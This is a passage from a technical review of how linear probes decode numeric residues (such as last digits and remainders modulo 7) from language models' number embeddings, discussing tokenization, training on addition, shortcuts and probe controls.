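The LSTM has more Fourier power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its probes perform at chance for every modulus. Its within-class scatter is uneven, with a condition number of 8,569, and its best Fisher ratio is about a hundredth of the Transformer's. Its spectrum closely resembles that of the raw number frequencies. Fu and colleagues suggest that its embeddings contain little about numbers beyond how common they are. If so, the LSTM is like the Transformer trained on resampled numbers in this respect.

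The 12-layer LSTM improved with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, as in a Transformer. It then reached κ = 85 at T = 2 and 39 at T = 10, and the condition number fell to 1,048. Recurrence can't be the reason the LSTM failed without them, because Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent too. Depth alone doesn't explain the failure either, since a four-layer LSTM fails in the same way.

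Residual connections make deep networks easier to train in general, so the original LSTM may just have learned less about language. It also had no normalisation layers and only 101 million parameters outside its embeddings, compared with about 185 million or more in the other designs. Comparing how well each model predicts text would help show whether the problem is specific to numbers.

The analysis by Yao and colleagues suggests a more specific reason. In a network with residual connections, a token's embedding reaches the output directly as well as through the layers. Training uses this direct path to adjust each embedding according to which tokens tend to come next. Yao and colleagues found that, in a 0.7-billion-parameter Transformer, the similarities between embeddings matched these next-token statistics most closely very early in training, before the embeddings began to reflect wider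 context. An LSTM without residual connections has no such direct path from input to output. This explanation for the missing residues is untested.

### Sums of several tokens

Residues can also become decodable when a model trains only on addition problems. Fu and colleagues trained the Transformer from scratch on such problems for 3 billion tokens. When the addends had one to nine digits, κ was near 100 for T = 2, 5 and 10 with either optimizer. A circular probe for T = 10 was right for 84 per cent of held-out numbers.

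Their explanation rests on how the tokenizer splits long numbers. Take 347,612 + 285,904 = 633,516, where each number has two tokens. The last token of the answer is 516, because 612 + 904 is 1,516 and the 1 carries over to the next position. In general, tokens in matching positions satisfy

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000,

with a carry of 0 or 1. A model that splits numbers this way has to do arithmetic modulo 1000, although nobody asked it for remainders.

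One way to do this is with waves. Suppose the model turns a + b into an angle, 2π(a + b)/P for some period P, and each possible answer c has an embedding with the angle 2πc/P. The score for c can then include the term cos(2π(a + b − c)/P), which is highest when a + b and c differ by a whole number of periods. For 612 + 904, the correct token is 516, which differs from the sum by 1,000. The term is therefore at its maximum for 516 when the period is 10, which divides 1,000, but not when the period is 7. Equivalently, 1,516 and 516 both leave 6 when divided by 10, but they leave 4 and 5 when divided by 7.

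The models also use the same matrix for their input embeddings and their output scores. Fu and colleagues point out that training on the answers therefore directly shapes the embeddings that the probes later read.

The argument explains the difference between 10 and 7, but it applies equally to every divisor of 1,000, so it gives no reason to favour 2, 5 and 10 over 4, 8 or 25. It also concerns only periodic patterns, and Theorem 1 shows that even a strong periodic pattern does not guarantee a successful linear probe.

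The success at T = 10 may have a more direct cause. Llama 3's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so the tokens of two numbers often cover different place values. In 1234 + 567 = 1801, the first number becomes 123 and 4, the second stays whole, and the answer becomes 180 and 1. The last token of the answer is (4 + 7) mod 10, so predicting it requires the last digit of 567. Training on sums of numbers with different lengths would therefore favor embeddings that make last digits easy to read.

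### Sums of one token

In the second addition task, no sum exceeded 999, so every number was a single token. Fu and colleagues trained four models on it, using two random seeds with each optimizer. Probes stayed near chance for every modulus in all four models, and a circular probe for T = 10 was right only 11 per cent of the time. The Fourier spectra differed between runs and peaked at frequencies unrelated to 2, 5 or 10.

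These sums never wrap around. If a + b = c and c is at most 999, the equation holds modulo 1,000, 1,111 or any other number. A wave of period 7.3 then supports the correct answer just as well as one of period 10, so the task doesn't favour any particular period.

One of the four models, trained with AdamW, nonetheless learned to add. After fitting its training pairs, it suddenly began to solve held-out pairs between about 1.5 and 2 billion tokens into training. The AdamW model with the other seed never did better than guessing on held-out pairs. The successful model clearly learned addition without linearly decodable residues in its embeddings. It may have used waves of other periods, or something else.

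Yao and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the random seed in much smaller networks, which learned to add two numbers from 1 to 40. Early in training, the embeddings lined up in numerical order, because the closer two numbers are, the more possible sums they share. The sums that involve a are spread evenly from a + 1 to a + 40, so a and b share 40 − |a − b| of them. The cosine similarity of their answer distributions is 1 − |a − b|/40, or 0.975 for neighbours such as 7 and 8.

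Later in training, the embeddings of odd and even numbers moved apart. Single-token addition can therefore produce a pattern of period 2, even though the task doesn't require one. But when Yao and colleagues changed only the random seed, the embeddings ended up with different frequencies.

The two tasks of Fu and colleagues differ in tokenization, but one also involves much longer numbers. They therefore also trained two models on the same six-digit sums, one with tokens of up to three digits and one with tokens of up to six. Only the model with shorter tokens developed the usual spikes and decodable residues. This comparison is better but still imperfect, because there are a million numbers of up to six digits, so each token in the second model occurs far less often during training. Training a single-token model on sums modulo 1000 would be a cleaner test, because it would bring back the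 wrap-around without changing the tokens.

Training can also reward such information explicitly. Barman and colleagues added a numerical code to the token embeddings of Llama-3.2-1B, along with training goals for its hidden states, such as predicting the length of the answer and where carries occur. Accuracy for the residue of a sum was 100 per cent modulo 2 and 95.8 per cent modulo 5, compared with 62.5 and 25.4 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell how much the extra goals contributed.

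### Changing the base

If the wrap-around at 1,000 determines which moduli probes can decode, writing numbers in another base should change those moduli. Fu and colleagues trained models on sums of up to six digits in bases 10, 15 and 16. The probes were perfect for T = 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and for T = 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, they did no better than chance, and the Fourier peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies.

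The base 15 result is good evidence that 2, 5 and 10 are special because of decimal notation. The failure in base 16 is harder to explain. Fu and colleagues propose an explanation based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that if p and q share no factor greater than 1, a number's residues modulo p and q together determine its residue modulo pq.

Addition modulo 10 therefore splits into two smaller problems that a model can solve separately. To find the last digit of 7 + 8, a model can add the residues modulo 2, which gives 1 + 0 = 1, and the residues modulo 5, which gives 2 + 3 = 5, or 0 modulo 5. The only digit with residue 1 modulo 2 and residue 0 modulo 5 is 5. Addition modulo 15 splits into problems modulo 3 and 5 in the same way. Addition modulo 16 does not, because 2 is the only prime factor of 16. Fu and colleagues conclude that training does too little to make a model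 learn residues for smaller moduli such as 2.

This proposal is untested, and it leaves a question open. In base 16, the last digit still determines whether a number is odd or even. For example, 347 is 15B in base 16, where B stands for 11, so it is odd. The parity of a sum also depends only on the parities of the two numbers, whatever the base. Parity is therefore just as easy to compute in base 16 as in base 10, and it still rules out half of the possible last digits. But base 16 lacks a second, independent problem that would determine which of the remaining digits is correct.

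The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the argument about tokens. Any power of 16 is a multiple of 2, 4, 8 and 16, so waves with these periods would survive the wrap-around in base 16, just as waves of period 10 do in base 10. By the token argument alone, residues modulo 2 should therefore have been decodable. Testing more bases would help to decide between the proposal and the token argument. Under the theorem, we would expect decodable residues modulo 2, 7 and 14 in base 14, and another failure in base 9.

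Earlier work suggests that such a base isn't an obstacle in itself. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find the largest number that divides two given integers. In bases 2, 4 and 1,024, all powers of 2, the models learned to answer correctly when the answer was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. They must therefore have learned to recognise even numbers and multiples of higher powers of 2. However, this task directly rewards recognising divisibility, and Charton examined the models' answers rather than probing their vectors.

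Charton's models also learned divisors in an order that resembles the probe results for pretrained language models. In base 1,000, where each token is a number from 0 to 999 as in Llama 3, one model had learned the answers built from the factors 2 and 5 after 84 rounds of 300,000 examples each. It then made no visible progress for about 100 rounds. Between rounds 188 and 193, its accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 jumped from 0.2 to 93 per cent.

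## What a high score shows, and which shortcuts also produce it

A linear probe trained on some of Llama 3 8B's number embeddings predicts the last digit of the others almost without error. Such a score supports the conclusion that the means of the ten last-digit classes are far enough apart, relative to the scatter within each class, for a linear classifier to sort numbers it has not seen. Embeddings in the same class must share something that the probe can learn from some of them and use to classify the rest.

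A high score doesn't show what the numbers in a residue class have in common. The class can coincide with a simpler property, such as a shared final character, and a probe that relies on that property, called a shortcut, scores just as well. Most shortcuts have a fairly easy control, but a control that detects one often misses the others.

### The last character

For T = 2, 5 and 10, a probe can score well if the model encodes only the last digit of a number token. Models also learn some of the spelling of ordinary words, although they receive tokens rather than letters. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a small generator to spell a token from its embedding alone and tested it on tokens left out of its training. It correctly spelled up to a third of the vocabulary from the embeddings of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two language models from 2019.

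Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, asked the simpler question of whether a token contains a given letter. Their best result was an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 93.7, for GPT-J. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, attribute the high figures in that paper to the letter z. Over the whole alphabet, they measured 88.0 per cent accuracy for GPT-J, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Some of that accuracy came from using token length as a shortcut, because longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. When they matched token lengths, accuracy fell to 84.0 per cent.

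The number of digits can't help a residue probe in the same way. Among the integers from 0 to 999, each last digit occurs in 1 one-digit number, 9 two-digit numbers and 90 three-digit numbers.

Two papers differ on whether letters are linearly decodable. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, used a neural-network probe because a linear classifier could not extract letters from embeddings. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, used logistic regression and could read a word's last letter in all 16 models they tested, with 73 per cent of the signal already in the embedding. The way they split their data may explain the difference. Hiraoka and Inui held out tokens, but Acharya and colleagues held out words, so a test word could end in the same token as a training word. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their probe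 may partly have learned which letter goes with which token.

Number embeddings don't have this problem, since each number is one token and the split puts it in either the training set or the test set. The near-perfect scores for T = 10 therefore mean that last digits are much easier to read linearly than last letters seem to be. One likely reason is that there are only ten digits and nearly every combination has its own token.

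Some of this information may come from the tokenizer. Sato and Sasano trained a small GPT-style model on text in which they had replaced every letter at random, so that spelling carried no meaning. Letter probes scored 50.0 per cent when the tokens were whole words, but 58.2 per cent with a tokenizer that merges frequent strings, because the merge rules affect which token can follow which. GPT-2 splits numbers by similar rules and might learn about digits the same way. Llama 3 splits numbers after every third digit, whatever the digits are, so this effect can't explain its scores.

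Changing the notation makes the test stricter. The probe that Gould and colleagues trained on Pythia-1.4B assigned both "twelve" and "February" to residue 2 modulo 10, although neither word ends in the character 2, so in that model the numbers in a class share more than a written symbol. But they all have the same last decimal digit, so evidence about remainders in general has to come from other moduli.

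### The last token of a long number

Fu and colleagues also probed numbers up to 999,999, which the tokenizers split into two or three tokens. They used the middle-layer hidden state at the last token. The table gives κ in per cent.

| Model | T = 1,000 | T = 100 | T = 10 | T = 5 | T = 2 | T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 98.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | −1.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | −1.8 |
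| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.4 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 99.7 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.1 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.1 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.3 | −0.5 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 98.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.7 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 92.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | −0.4 |

For most of these moduli, the last token determines the residue. This weakens their claim that the test is harder than the one on single tokens because the last token does not determine the number and the model has to carry information across tokens. Llama 3 groups digits from the left, so 347612 becomes 347 and 612, and 612 fixes the residue modulo 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000. In a five-digit number such as 12345, the last token is 45, which is enough for every modulus in the table except 7 and 1,000. In 1234, it is 4, which is enough for 2, 5 and 10.

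A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the token it is reading. Holding out numbers doesn't prevent this, because if 347612 is in the test set, the training set can still contain 120612 and 905612, which have the same last token and the same residue for every modulus in the table except 7.

We can calculate how accurate a probe on Llama 3 would be if it only recognised the last token. Suppose Fu and colleagues drew their numbers uniformly. Then 90 per cent have six digits, and the last token gives their residue modulo 1,000. Another 9 per cent have five digits, and the probe would guess the missing hundreds digit correctly one time in ten. It would therefore be right for about 91.0 per cent of all numbers. The two larger Llama models score 92.1 per cent and the smallest 88.4. For T = 100 the same calculation gives 99.2 per cent, slightly more than any Llama model achieves. The results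 in these rows do not require the hidden state to contain a digit from an earlier token.

However, this comparison depends on how the numbers were sampled. If a third of them had four digits, a third five and a third six, token recognition would reach only about 37 per cent at T = 1,000, and a score of 92.1 would be strong evidence that Llama 3 carries digits forward. Separate scores for four-digit and five-digit numbers would show whether it does.

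The GPT-2 rows are better evidence. Its vocabulary lacks 181 of the integers from 0 to 999, so at least 18 per cent of uniformly drawn numbers must end in a token shorter than three digits (apart from a few that end in a longer one, such as a year). A probe that only recognised the last token could reach about 84 per cent at T = 1,000, but GPT-2's κ is 98.1. GPT-2 therefore gives one of the clearest signs that attention brings earlier digits to the last position. Mamba-2.8B, which lacks 123 of the tokens and has no attention, gives similar evidence for a recurrent model.

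For T = 7, knowing only the last token leaves all seven residues about equally likely. Since 1,000 is one less than a multiple of 7, a number made of the tokens a and b has the residue (b − a) mod 7. In 347612, for example, the tokens 347 and 612 have residues 4 and 3, so the number's residue is 3 − 4 = −1, which is 6 modulo 7. This is the only column where the residue depends on every token, and all seven models are at or close to chance in it.

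That failure is unsurprising, because the same models hardly encode residues modulo 7 for single tokens. A more interesting test would use T = 3 and Llama 3 8B, whose single-token embeddings give n mod 3 almost perfectly. The number's residue is then (a + b) mod 3. A linear probe would score at chance if the vector only stored a mod 3 and b mod 3 separately, just as it would with separate digit codes, so a high score would mean that the model had combined the two residues.

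### Coarser residues and separate digits

The parity shortcut at T = 4 has a general form. If d divides T, a probe that recovers only n mod d and guesses the rest has an accuracy of d/T, which gives

κ = (d/T − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T) = (d − 1)/(T − 1).

| T | What the probe recovers | Accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | parity | 50% | 33.3% |
| 6 | parity | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 6 | n mod 3 | 50% | 40.0% |
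| 8 | parity | 25% | 14.3% |
| 8 | n mod 4 | 50% | 42.9% |
| 9 | n mod 3 | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 10 | parity | 20% | 11.1% |
| 10 | n mod 5 | 50% | 44.4% |
| 100 | last digit | 10% | 9.1% |

Fu and colleagues describe their own Transformer's κ of 34.9 at T = 4 as nontrivial. Since its parity probe is slightly less than perfect, parity alone would give a κ of 32.0. The remaining 2.9 points are about 1.4 standard errors for 1,000 predictions. It is quite possible that this model encodes nothing about n mod 4 beyond whether n is odd or even.

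A probe may score clearly above the parity line even if the model doesn't combine digits. Suppose the vectors contain separate codes for the last digit and the tens digit. If the tens digit is even, numbers ending in 0, 4 or 8 have residue 0 modulo 4, and those ending in 2 or 6 have residue 2. If the tens digit is odd, the two residues are swapped. A linear probe can read parity from the last digit and then, for even numbers, choose residue 0 when the tens digit is even and residue 2 when it is odd. This is right for three of the five even last digits, and the same method works equally well for odd numbers, so the overall accuracy is 60 per cent and κ is 46.7.

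For T = 4, only accuracy above this level is evidence that embeddings encode combinations of digits. The Transformer scores well below it. GPT-2 scores above it, at 64.5, and the other seven pretrained models score between 77.6 and 98.8. The embeddings of these eight models must therefore contain some joint code for the last two digits. That code could still reflect only spelling. For instance, all numbers ending in 48 could share a direction, since ten numbers below 1,000 have each two-digit ending.

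Acharya and colleagues give an example of how much a baseline of this kind can change a result. They measured how much of the last-letter signal at the end of a prompt remains when the prompt doesn't ask for the letter. Half remained when they compared it with always guessing the most common answer, but none remained when they compared it with the best predictor that sees only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. The equivalent for residues would be to report how far scores exceed what the separate digits can achieve.

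### Round numbers

People write 100 and 250 more often than 97 and 253, and embeddings can reflect how common a token is. Suppose frequency perfectly distinguished multiples of ten from other numbers but carried no other information. A probe for T = 10 would get the 100 multiples of ten right and could put all the other numbers in a single class, getting another 100 right, for a κ of 11.1. The same information would give a κ of 12.5 at T = 5 and 20 at T = 2.

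In practice, frequency seems to help a probe less. Fu and colleagues' probes that received only each number's frequency scored at chance for every modulus, as did their probes on the Transformer trained with randomly resampled numbers. Frequency is therefore a poor explanation for a κ of 85 or 99, but it is worth checking when a probe scores 10 or 20, particularly if the correct predictions are mostly for round numbers.

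### Control tasks and what they miss

A probe with enough capacity might learn the task by itself, using the vectors only to tell inputs apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a second task whose labels are random. In their main example, the real task is to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising each word's tag. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

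| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network is much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the vectors, which came from ELMo, an early language model. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off parts of it during training, did not reliably help the neural networks. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 helped more, raising selectivity to 16.6.

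The same control for residues would give each integer a random label from 0 to T − 1, but it adds no information when researchers split the data by number. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe's accuracy on the control task can reach at most the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance on the rest. With number embeddings split this way, that share is zero because no test number occurs in training. If 347 is in the test set and its random label is 4, a probe can't learn that label from the training set. Every probe, however powerful, therefore gets about 1/T on the control task, and selectivity is just the accuracy on the real residues minus chance.

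Random labels are informative when the same number or token appears in both the training and test sets. Operands recur in both sets in Barman and colleagues' experiment, where a probe predicts a mod 10 with 87.0 per cent accuracy. Assigning a random digit to each value of a and training a probe to predict it would show how much of that accuracy could come from memorisation. For numbers up to 999,999, assigning a random label to each last token would show how accurate a probe can be by recognising that token alone.

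Selectivity depends on the model as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) compared GPT-2 with a copy whose parameters they had reset at random. A logistic regression probe scored 48.8 per cent on random tags with the trained model and 35.8 per cent with the reset one. The trained vectors made words easier to tell apart, so the probe could memorise their tags more easily. A difference in selectivity between two models may therefore reflect how well each distinguishes its inputs.

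Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the aim behind control tasks altogether. In their view, a probe should estimate the mutual information between a label R and a vector V,

I(R; V) = H(R) − H(R | V),

where H(R) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(R | V) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. The loss of any probe gives an upper bound on H(R | V), and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Researchers should therefore use the most accurate probe they can train, and the question of whether the probe extracted the label or learned the task makes no difference.

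If every number has a different embedding, the embedding determines the number and therefore its residue. H(R | V) is then zero, and the mutual information between embedding and residue is log₂ T, or 3.32 bits for T = 10 and 2.81 bits for T = 7. This value is the same for GPT-2, DeepSeek-V3 and a table of random vectors, yet the accuracy of linear probes differs greatly between models. The probes must therefore be measuring how easily a simple classifier can extract the residue, and Pimentel and colleagues say that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction. Their argument is a good reason not to describe a low linear score as missing information, but a weaker reason to give up linear probes, because the restriction to linear classifiers makes the comparison between models possible.

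Their framework also suggests a way to measure the spelling shortcut. They compare the information in a vector with the information in a simplified version of it, and call the difference the gain. If the simplified version keeps only the last digit, it contains all 3.32 bits of information about the remainder for T = 10, so the gain is zero. The last digit contains one of the two bits for T = 4, one of the three for T = 8, and almost none of the information for T = 3, 7 and 9.

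### Baselines that share the shortcut

A more useful control uses random labels that are as easy to compute from the last digit as the real ones. For T = 5, the residue classes pair last digit 0 with 5, 1 with 6, and so on. There are 945 ways to divide ten digits into five pairs. A researcher could train a probe on each of, say, 100 random pairings, in which 0 might go with 3 and 1 with 8, and rank the true pairing among them by probe accuracy. If the embeddings only gave each last digit its own direction, a probe would learn all pairings about equally well. A true pairing near the top would suggest that the model represents numbers five apart similarly.

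For Fu and colleagues' Transformer, the true pairing, which puts digits five apart together, might even rank low. Its probe did worse at T = 5 than at T = 10, as we would expect if digits five apart lie on opposite sides of a circle. For parity, the same control compares the split into even and odd digits with the other 125 ways to divide the digits into two groups of five. The control is uninformative for T = 10, because shuffling the ten labels leaves the task unchanged.

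Another baseline trains the same probe on the digits themselves. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, combined this with a test on an untrained network. The experiment used small transformers that read a number in base 8, one digit per token, and learned to produce the next term of its Collatz sequence (half the number if it is even, three times the number plus one if it is odd). Logistic regression probes then tried to recover various properties of the input or the answer:

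| What the probe reads | n mod 16 | First digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The input digits | 100% | 60.7% |
| Untrained network | 100% | 85.2% |
| Network after 2,000 steps | 100% | 93.9% |
| Network after 160,000 steps | 100% | 99.5% |

In base 8, the last two digits determine n mod 16. The probe recovered this residue perfectly from the raw digits, a network with random parameters and a network at step 2,000, although the model did not solve the task on new numbers until about step 44,000. Only the first digit of the answer, which can depend on many input digits, distinguished the trained network from the others. Probes trained on random labels scored at chance throughout, so this usual control would not have detected the shortcut.

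Gomezjurado Gonzalez also decoded residues well above chance from an untrained copy of Pythia-160M, and concludes that a probe result on a digit task counts as evidence of learning only if it is compared with both baselines. How much the baselines matter depends on where in the model the probe reads. In an untrained Llama 3, the embedding of 347 is a random vector with no connection to the digit 7, so a probe tested on held-out numbers would score at chance. Any clear success on single-token embeddings therefore comes from training.

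In an untrained Llama 3, the middle-layer hidden state at the end of a longer number would still contain the random embedding of the last token, such as 612, because each layer adds to the vector it receives. With enough training numbers, a probe could learn the residue for each possible last token. An untrained copy might therefore come close to the trained model's scores for every modulus in the table of long numbers except 7, where both would be at chance. Fu and colleagues could check this without training any more language models.

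For moduli such as 3, 4 and 7, researchers can also test whether the vectors contain information about the residue beyond the separate digits. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's vectors from known features, instead of features from vectors, and measures how much worse the prediction gets when one feature is left out. The paper applies this method to grammar and speech, where a probe for grammatical category may be recognising individual words. For numbers, the features could be the digit in each place and n mod 7. If leaving out n mod 7 made the prediction worse for held-out numbers, the embeddings would have a component that follows the residue and that no sum of separate digit codes can produce. For T = 2, 5 and 10 the test always gives zero, because the last digit already determines the residue.

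### Counting the effort

Description-length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, directly accounts for the probe's effort. Barez and colleagues describe this as a move from asking whether a property can be extracted to asking how easily it can be. In one version, an imagined sender and receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far. Sending a label to which the current probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

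For T = 10, the residues of 1,000 numbers take 3,322 bits to encode if the vectors don't help predict them. Suppose the first 100 residues take the full 3.32 bits each, and the probe then gives every correct residue a probability of 90 per cent. The remaining 900 take 0.15 bits each, and the total falls to about 469 bits. A probe that needs 800 examples to do well would have a much higher total, even with the same final accuracy.

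Measuring description length would help in comparing neural-network probes with linear ones, or two models that both score close to 99 at T = 3. It also avoids the problem that mutual information is the same for every model. But at T = 10 the remainder is the last digit, which is about the easiest thing a probe could learn, so a short description is no better evidence that the model computes remainders than high accuracy is. The important comparison is with the same probe's description length on the raw digits.

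## What a chance or below-chance score shows

If a linear probe for n mod 7 does no better than guessing, the model may not encode the residue. Or it may encode the residue in a form that a linear probe can't read, at a layer or token that the researcher didn't probe, or too weakly for the probe to learn it from the numbers available. Štefánik and colleagues therefore treat a probe's accuracy as a lower bound on how accurately a model represents numbers. Some published scores are far worse than guessing, and these need a different explanation.

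### Absent, or too weak to learn

The absence of the residue from the model is the hardest of these causes to establish. It is best supported for the Transformer that Fu and colleagues trained on randomly resampled numbers, because the training text contained no information about a number except its frequency. For an ordinary model, a researcher has to show that the probe would have found the residue if it were present.

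One way to test whether a probe could have detected a signal comes from brain imaging, where researchers use similar classifiers to predict what a person is seeing or doing. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) recommends running the same analysis on made-up data whose content is known. For residues, a researcher could add a small vector that depends only on n mod 7 to each embedding, and enlarge it until the probe succeeds. If the probe scores at chance on the original embeddings but detects the planted vector at a tenth of their typical length, any similar signal already in the model is probably weaker than that.

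A real signal can easily be too weak for 900 training numbers. Suppose the even and odd numbers form two bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their means are a distance Δ apart. A simple linear classifier assigns each new number to the nearer of the two class means, which it estimates from m training numbers per class. Its accuracy is approximately

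Φ( ½Δ² / √(Δ² + 2d/m) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term 2d/m comes from errors in the estimated means, which add up over all the dimensions. With Δ = 1 and unlimited training data, the classifier is right 69 per cent of the time. In 1,024 dimensions, it is right 58 per cent of the time with 450 training numbers per class and 53 per cent with 50. With 50 per class, a researcher could easily mistake the result for chance.

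A researcher can test for a weak signal by training the probe on 100, 200, 400 and 900 numbers. If accuracy is still rising at 900, more data would probably raise it further. Llama 3 has only 1,000 single-token numbers, which limits the data for probing its embeddings, but probes of hidden states can also use longer numbers, of which there are many more.

A researcher can also test for a difference between classes without training a classifier. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues give evidence in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* that a classifier's accuracy can be worse at detecting a difference between groups than a proper statistical test. For residues, such a test could compare the between-class scatter Tr(S_B) with its values for shuffled labels. A clear difference from the shuffled values would show that the class means differ, even if a probe can't yet use that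 difference.

Small test sets cause the opposite problem. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites simulations in which classifiers reached 70 per cent accuracy on two-class problems with meaningless labels.

### Another layer or another token

Levy and Geva leave the first layers out of their averages because a model needs several layers to combine the tokens of a long number. Mistral 7B, for example, reads one digit at a time. Before the first layer, its vector at the last token of 347 is the embedding of the digit 7, the same as for 1237, so the 2,000 numbers in their experiment have only ten different vectors there. A probe could read n mod 10 from these vectors perfectly, but no probe of any kind could do noticeably better than chance on n mod 7, because the model still holds the other digits at other tokens.

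Results the model has to calculate appear in even later layers. Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit addition problems and probed the hidden state at the equals sign for the first digit of the model's answer. Accuracy rose through the model's 26 layers and levelled off at about 92 per cent only in the last four or five. When they plotted the hidden states along their main directions of variation, the digits were not clearly separated at layer 15 but formed clusters in a rough circle at layer 25.

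A low score at a single layer is weak evidence that the model lacks the residue. Fu and colleagues' scores for T = 7 on numbers up to 999,999 are all close to zero, but they come from one middle layer of each model. Probing every layer would show whether the residue appears in another one.

The score also depends on which token is probed. Barman and colleagues barely beat chance when probing for the last digit of a sum at the position where the answer begins, perhaps because Llama doesn't yet need that digit when the sum has four digits. Probing again after the model has written the first three digits would test whether it computes the last one then.

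### Present, but out of a linear probe's reach

In Fu and colleagues' own Transformer, linear probes reached 86.9 per cent accuracy for T = 10 but 70.8 per cent for T = 5. This gap is the clearest sign of a residue that a linear probe can't fully read.

If the last digits lie on a decagon, each residue class modulo 5 combines two opposite corners, such as 2 and 7, which cancel out in the class mean. The same happens to every wave that changes sign when the digit changes by 5, namely those of period 10, 10/3 and 2. The means of the ten last-digit classes can differ along nine independent directions, five from these waves and four from the waves of period 5 and 5/2. A probe for T = 10 can use differences between class means along all nine directions, but a probe for T = 5 can use only those along the last four.

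Some loss of accuracy is therefore likely in any arrangement. Suppose each last digit had its own equally strong direction, with Gaussian noise of the same size in every direction. If the probe for T = 10 scored 86.9 per cent, the probes for T = 5 and T = 2 would then score about 78 and 81 per cent. The Transformer's scores are 70.8 and 98 per cent. Compared with this supposed case, its embeddings seem to encode parity much more strongly and the waves of period 5 and 5/2 more weakly.

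Researchers could check this by training a probe for T = 5 on even numbers only and testing it on odd ones. Among even numbers, the last digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 have the residues 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3, so the probe only has to tell five digits apart. There are three simple possibilities for the odd numbers:

- If the model places numbers on a circle by their residue modulo 5, the probe works equally well on odd numbers.
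- If each digit has an unrelated direction, accuracy falls to about 20 per cent.
- If the digits form a decagon, the probe gets every odd number wrong. The digit 7, for example, has residue 2 but lies between 6 and 8, which have residues 1 and 3.

A neural-network probe should close most of the gap between T = 5 and T = 10, because it can detect the ten digits separately and then merge them. Fu and colleagues ran both a neural network and a kernel method on the models they trained, but they present the results only as plots and don't discuss whether either probe succeeds at a modulus where the linear probe fails. Their scores for the eight pretrained models come from linear probes alone, so GPT-2 might still contain n mod 7 in a non-linear form.

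Studies of other properties suggest that non-linear probes help only sometimes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tries to predict from a model's hidden states whether it will answer a question correctly. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a neural network 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. But when the task was to predict how often the model would succeed, the neural network got worse by more than the linear probe did at high reasoning effort.

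A successful result from a neural-network probe also needs a control. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a neural-network probe for an object's colour included the right answer in its top ten guesses 82 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. With control labels it scored 88 to 99 per cent, so the first result was not evidence that the models' vectors contained the colour. For n mod 7, the control should be the same network trained on the raw digits.

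If a neural network can't decode a value from the hidden state, that doesn't prove the value is absent either. For some tasks in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, adding a vector to a model's hidden state made the model produce the right answer 46 to 90 per cent of the time, although three decoders, including a neural network, could not recover that answer.

A probe sometimes scores poorly because it is the wrong kind of linear model. Sun and colleagues' probe that rounds a single value to a digit did poorly at every layer of Gemma, while logistic regression, the circular probe and a neural network all reached about 92 per cent.

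A decagon shows how badly a single value can fail. The least-squares fit assigns these values to the ten digits:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

After rounding, only the digit 4 is predicted correctly, and only because its predicted value of 3.5 rounds up. Accuracy is therefore 10 per cent, the chance level, even though logistic regression separates the same points perfectly.

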